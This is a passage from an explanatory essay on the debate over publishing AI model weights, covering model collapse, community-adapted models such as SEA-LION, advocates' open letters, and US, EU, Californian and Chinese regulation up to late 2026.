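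Both groups' results make old human text valuable for training the next model, whether that model is open or closed. Shumailov and colleagues also wanted developers to share information that would help them recognise machine-written text. Open weights make this harder, because nobody keeps a central record of what people generate with their own copies.

### Do adapted open models add variety?

Supporters of open models argue that communities can adapt them to their own languages and tastes, so that culture depends less on the choices of a few companies. The argument is strongest for languages that those companies neglect. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open model from 2022, on 46 human languages. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has adapted open models to Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. It did not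 need the original developers' permission for each change, and other people can download and alter the results. Brinkmann and colleagues thought that language models could help to preserve cultural diversity if developers chose the training data with that in mind, and open weights let many more people attempt this.

But an adapted model starts with what its parent model learned in training. AI Singapore built versions of SEA-LION on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and developers have built many other models on Alibaba's Qwen. Fine-tuning can improve a model's Thai, or give it one illustrator's style, while leaving most of its other behaviour unchanged. A model might therefore write correct Thai but still organise an argument or choose a metaphor as its parent would in English.

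The river metaphors are the most direct evidence that the number of models is a poor measure of variety. The 43 open-weight models were not all copies of one parent, yet nine in ten answers used the same image. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, tune their models to please similar raters and sometimes train on answers from one another's models. Publishing the weights does not change this. If the training data are also public, a community can at least see what is missing and add it.

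Variety also depends on which models people use. If a country had 1,000 community models but 90 per cent of writers used the same one, two writers picked at random would both be using that model 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), however different the other 999 were. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one hosted chatbot may serve millions of people.

None of these studies compared a community that writes with its own adapted model to a similar community that uses a general chatbot. Researchers could make a similar comparison with Padmakumar and He's design by asking Thai writers for essays with SEA-LION, with the model it was adapted from, with a closed model and without help. Comparing the SEA-LION essays with those written using the original model would show what the community's work had added. The unaided essays would provide the human baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues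 could not collect, as long as the researchers made sure nobody secretly used a chatbot.

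## What did open-source advocates reply, and what did governments decide?

On 31 October 2023, the day before a British government summit on AI safety, the non-profit software organisation Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter defending open models. The letter acknowledged that people could abuse such models, but argued that the same was true of closed technology and that public access and scrutiny made technology "safer, not more dangerous".

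More than 1,800 people signed the letter, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, the French minister for digital affairs, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Narayanan and Schneier also signed, although Schneier had warned in June that nobody might be responsible for the misuse of open models. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so the letter is a general case for openness and gives little help in deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

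### Replies to the two senators

Some advocates had already answered Blumenthal and Hawley's letter to Meta in June 2023. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but that he did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. The largest closed models were several times LLaMA's size, with roughly 175 to 512 billion weights. Manning thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it.

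Manning's judgement was about the models of 2023 and does not apply to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Regulating use also works best when somebody can see how a model is used, which is difficult when it runs on a private computer.

Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models, had helped create a widely used anti-spam system. He said it made no sense to generate spam with a language model because spammers had much cheaper methods. His reply fits bulk spam better than the personalised messages that Ladish and others feared. Prakash also compared language models to programming languages, which society doesn't restrict even though people write malicious programs in them. The comparison is weaker for people who can't program, since a programming language doesn't write the program for them.

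Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the senators' letter a threat. He expected politicians to regulate open source without passing a law, by putting pressure on the companies that host open models. Civitai came under similar pressure in 2025, though mainly from payment companies.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Advocates often compare open models with open-source software, where outsiders can find mistakes that the programmers missed. Outsiders also find flaws in open models. Irregular and two governments' institutes could test GLM-5.3 on their own machines, so Z.ai could not have stopped them by closing their accounts.

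The comparison is less convincing for understanding and repairing flaws. Weights do not show why a model behaves as it does, and many developers publish them without the training data. Thiel needed such data to find the illegal images used to train Stable Diffusion.

A corrected version also rarely replaces every copy of a model. If 400,000 people have downloaded a model and 70 per cent switch to the corrected version, 120,000 still have the flawed one. Some may have kept it because of the flaw. Openness therefore makes flaws easier to find but harder to fix in every copy. Which effect matters more depends on whether the flaw mainly endangers the user or lets the user endanger others.

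### Research that needs the weights

Scientists can learn a lot by asking a closed model questions, but some experiments require changing the model or looking inside it. To study model collapse as they did, Shumailov and colleagues needed a model they could retrain repeatedly.

That experiment used a model with only 125 million weights, so it does not show that science needs the most powerful models to be public. But results from small models may not hold for large ones. For example, Casper and colleagues left open whether web search would undo the benefits of filtered training data in a large model. If only the developer can test this, the public has to trust a company that has an interest in the result.

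### Who holds the power

LeCun's main argument was political. He expected people to eventually get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought it would be dangerous for a few companies to control them. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control. He wanted the underlying models to be a shared resource that people from different cultures could contribute to, much as they do to Wikipedia.

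But volunteers can write an encyclopedia article on any computer, while training a large model takes a data centre. Meta's 2,048 processors ran for about 21 days to train the largest LLaMA:

2,048 processors × 21 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.03 million processor-hours

At an illustrative price of $2 per hour, a single training run would cost about $2 million, excluding staff. Later models have needed far more. People who downloaded LLaMA could adapt it, but they depended on Meta for a successor, and Meta has since stopped publishing Llama models.

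Public weights still limit a company's power in one respect, because a company that stops publishing them can't take back the models people already have. A hospital or a newspaper can go on using an old model after the developer changes its prices or its politics. This protection weakens as the model becomes outdated, and users of the largest models still depend on whoever owns the computers that run them. That dependence also limits the argument that users of open models keep control of their data, since a firm that rents machines has to trust their owner.

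### Would restrictions push development abroad?

Manning and William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, pointed out that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had just published a model better than LLaMA. Manning concluded that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference to the spread of language models. Falcon asked what the US government was going to do about it: "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?"

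Events since then support one part of this argument and count against another. By 2026 most of the leading open models came from China, and an American law against publishing weights would not have stopped Chinese companies from publishing theirs. But development of the leading open models moved abroad even though the United States never passed such a law, so restrictions cannot be the reason.

The argument also depends on foreign developers being able to build whatever American ones withhold. They would need enough chips to do so, and governments can limit their access to chips.

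### Alternatives to publishing the weights

Seger and colleagues agreed with many of the advocates' aims but argued that developers of the most dangerous models could pursue those aims by other means.

| Aim | What a developer could do instead | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Give vetted auditors and researchers deep access, and pay people who report flaws | The developer usually chooses who gets access |
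| Research and new products | Offer the model through an API, and publish some of the code, data or tests | Outsiders cannot freely alter the model or keep a copy |
| Learning about risks before a full release | Release the model in stages, starting with a smaller or restricted version | Early users may not discover what later ones do |
| Sharing power and profits | Give the public a say in decisions, and distribute part of the profits | The company may not keep its promise |

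The drawbacks in the table mostly arise from having to trust the developer. A government could reduce this problem by requiring companies to admit qualified auditors. It is harder to replace open release as a way of sharing control. A researcher with supervised access can study a model quite well, but a small country that worries about depending on an American company will still depend on it.

Seger and colleagues expected the benefits of publishing to outweigh the risks for most models, and considered these alternatives an unnecessary burden in those cases.

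### Who stood to gain

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, titled *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*. In business, a moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors. The engineer argued that hobbyists working on LLaMA were spending hundreds of dollars to solve problems on which Google was spending millions, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He credited much of this to LoRA, which let many people improve a model cheaply and combine their improvements. He wrote that because the leaked LLaMA model was Meta's, Meta had in effect acquired unpaid labour from around the world. He wanted Google to publish some of its models and lead the open community.

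The memo was one employee's opinion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said it was genuine but he disagreed with its conclusions. Its forecast was too bold, because more than three years later the best open models still trailed the best closed ones, which many customers still paid for. But the memo is good evidence that people inside a closed developer regarded open models as a commercial threat while politicians were discussing whether to restrict them.

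Steven Weber, a political scientist at Berkeley, emphasized that motive. He told VentureBeat that Microsoft, acting through OpenAI, was as frightened of open models as it had once been of Linux, the free operating system. Falcon said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together, but he offered no evidence, and the senators had plenty of their own reasons to write to Meta.

Advocates of openness had commercial interests too. Meta earns its money from advertising, so free language models hurt its rivals' products more than its own. Mistral AI used its open models to attract customers, and Prakash's and Falcon's companies sold services to people building with such models. These interests are a reason to check the advocates' claims carefully, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

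### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day before Mozilla's letter appeared. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. It also directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of publishing weights, but it did not forbid anyone to publish them.

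An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. For models that use all their weights for every token, a common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The model that had alarmed the senators was therefore far below the order's threshold, which was about 180 times higher.

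During the consultation, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sent the department a joint letter. They urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published its report on 30 July 2024. It recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. The agency considered the models' marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and remain able to act if the risks grew.

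The NTIA's call for monitoring was a reasonable response to the evidence of 2024, but monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the warnings in time. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but CAISI has still done much of the monitoring the NTIA wanted, including tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer to holding open developers responsible for what others did with their models. Senate Bill 1047, debated in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable precautions against mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The duty would have covered copies that other people had modified.

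*California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* (Reason, 2024) argued that developers would need "superhuman foresight" to comply with the bill and would keep their models closed to avoid lawsuits. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made the same prediction. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li expected the bill to cripple academic research.

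These critics had identified a real difficulty, but Reason exaggerated it, since the bill required reasonable care, not perfect prevention. An amendment also made anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning responsible for the result. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would still have had to plan for it. Whether this was unfair depends on what one thinks a developer owes the public when it knows users can remove the safeguards in an afternoon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of where people used them.

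### The European exemption and its limit

In July 2023, while politicians were still negotiating the European Union's AI Act, six organisations, including Creative Commons, Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI, published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They warned that rules written for large companies could overwhelm volunteers and small laboratories. They asked the EU to make clear that people could develop parts of AI systems together and post them publicly without taking on the duties of a company selling a finished product, and to keep the requirements for general-purpose models proportionate.

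Open-source advocates got much of what they asked for in the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare most of the technical documents the Act requires of other developers. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The summary partly answers the objection that weights alone permit little scrutiny, but it does not let anyone search the data as Thiel searched LAION's list.

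The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, published in July 2024, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

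Guidelines from the European Commission narrow the exemption further. A licence does not count as free and open if it imposes conditions on companies with very many users, as Llama's does. The same guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Hardly any hobbyists will use that much for fine-tuning. The threshold protects harmless tinkering but leaves the duties with the original developer, who can no longer control the altered copies.

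### The American plan of July 2025

The Trump administration went further than the NTIA. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left the decision about publishing a model to its developer. The plan repeated the advocates' arguments that start-ups could build on open models without depending on a closed supplier, that organisations with sensitive data could run the models themselves, and that academics needed them for research.

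It added the strategic argument that open American models could become the standard in business and research worldwide and spread American values. The government promised to help researchers and start-ups get computing power. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for signs of censorship and Communist Party propaganda.

A year later the strategic argument looked different, because Chinese models were becoming that standard.

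### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Reports soon followed that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Four days later, on 24 July 2026, a group of companies and organisations published a letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories.

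The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own, strengthen competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its own security breach is a fair example of that need.

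Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that the letter never mentions China. The article also said that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but this is true only of models they had built themselves, because Microsoft had long sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed the letter on the first day. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories around 27 July, and Willison (2026) counted 235 a few days later in *Open letters about AI development*. The final count comes from the letter's page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*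 (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Who had signed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others |
| About 27 July | 77 | Google and OpenAI had joined on 25–26 July |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon was on the list by now |
| 3 August | More than 270 | SpaceX was on the list by now, but not Anthropic |

Elon Musk endorsed the letter on the first day, according to Ergocun (2026). Lightning AI and Lambert's newsletter *Interconnects* also signed it.

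The long list of signatories shows that many businesses relied on open models, or at least did not want to be seen opposing them. It is weaker evidence that open models are safe, because few of the signatories specialise in safety. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang promoted the letter, sells processors both to companies that run their own models and to closed developers. Google and OpenAI gave up nothing by signing, since the letter does not ask anyone to publish a model. Huang said the world needed both closed and open frontier models.

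### Amodei's reply

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety as an excuse to protect its business. On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed with the letter that they widened access, strengthened some kinds of competition and gave customers more control.

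Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether model weights were public, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks. He thought open models might well be riskier in those areas, but that banning American companies from using them would not help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

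He proposed three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on large numbers of a stronger model's answers. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

The letter's signatories agreed with Amodei more than the quarrel suggested. They defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models called for targeted legal measures, and they wanted rigorous evaluation. Their main disagreement with him was over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example was biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from easily available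 materials, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well.

The example is a good objection to a general rule that openness favours defenders, but it does not show that attackers have the advantage in every field. A software company can release a fix within hours, though many users will be slow to install it. Amodei wanted each model tested to settle the question.

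Mandatory testing could keep particular models closed without banning open weights in general. The developer of a closed model with a dangerous ability can argue that filters and monitoring contain it. Developers can't rely on those safeguards once they publish the weights, so an open model may be able to pass only if it lacks the ability altogether. Amodei mentioned training methods that might let developers leave such abilities out. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's cooperation. He thought this was possible because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

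All three of his measures would also help Anthropic commercially, by slowing Chinese competitors or raising their costs. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said that many people in the closed companies sincerely believed their safety warnings, but that the firms were "definitely vulnerable" to cheaper models. He said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the firms "don't have huge moats", much as the Google engineer had written in 2023.

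### Chinese models, in Washington and in Beijing

The United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models by the middle of October. It also had not put their developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. It relied on narrower measures, such as excluding the models from government purchases. Closed developers also made their models harder to copy. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could reveal the model's reasoning.

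*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are the obvious point, since a government can stop a shipment of processors but can't stop people from sharing weights by torrent. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives wanted to add further chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

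In July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, presented his country as the defender of openness. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this was awkward for the American companies, whose letter made much the same case. But on 16 October, China's government proposed restricting exports of advanced AI technology. The draft added 40 technologies to a list of controlled exports. It would ban companies from exporting 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters had to start registering their deals immediately, before the rules were final.

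The draft covers models that pass thresholds including 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights or a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion weights. The commerce ministry said the rules would not cover websites and APIs, so foreigners could still use Chinese models through them.

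If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, China could restrict its best open models more tightly than the United States ever restricted its own. Licensing technology to foreigners requires registration, and an open licence grants rights to everyone, including foreigners, but ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model. The draft had not stopped such releases by November, when Moonshot AI published the even larger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

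### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for regulating frontier models that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of the most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the evaluations and how much power the government has.

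| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Government's power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can block models it finds unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent organisations | Must approve a model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

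The MONITOR Act would affect open developers most, because a model would need approval before anyone could download it. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. If so, the administration had departed sharply from its July 2025 plan, which left the decision to release a model to its developer.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. For open models, much would depend on how courts applied this to a copy that a stranger had fine-tuned. The same problem had divided people over California's bill. The sponsors describe their proposal as a minimum that states could exceed, and Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that they were still seeking advice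 on the text.

An earlier draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had tested a model as a closed service could not simply rely on the old results when it published the weights. The draft applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and theft of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident. Only developers that had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety plan, which would spare most universities and volunteer groups.

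The July draft also contains a version of the marginal-risk test. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore cite a library or a website as an existing source, but not a rival's open model. This partly solves the problem of the moving baseline, because developers could not use one model's release to justify the next.

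None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to start again. Timing matters more for open models than for closed ones, because an order to block a model would do little good once people had downloaded it. The SAFE AI Act would give the government emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. In September, Mozilla put the lag between the best closed American models and their open competitors at just over four months. If the lag stays that short, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones more than a year before those measures take effect.
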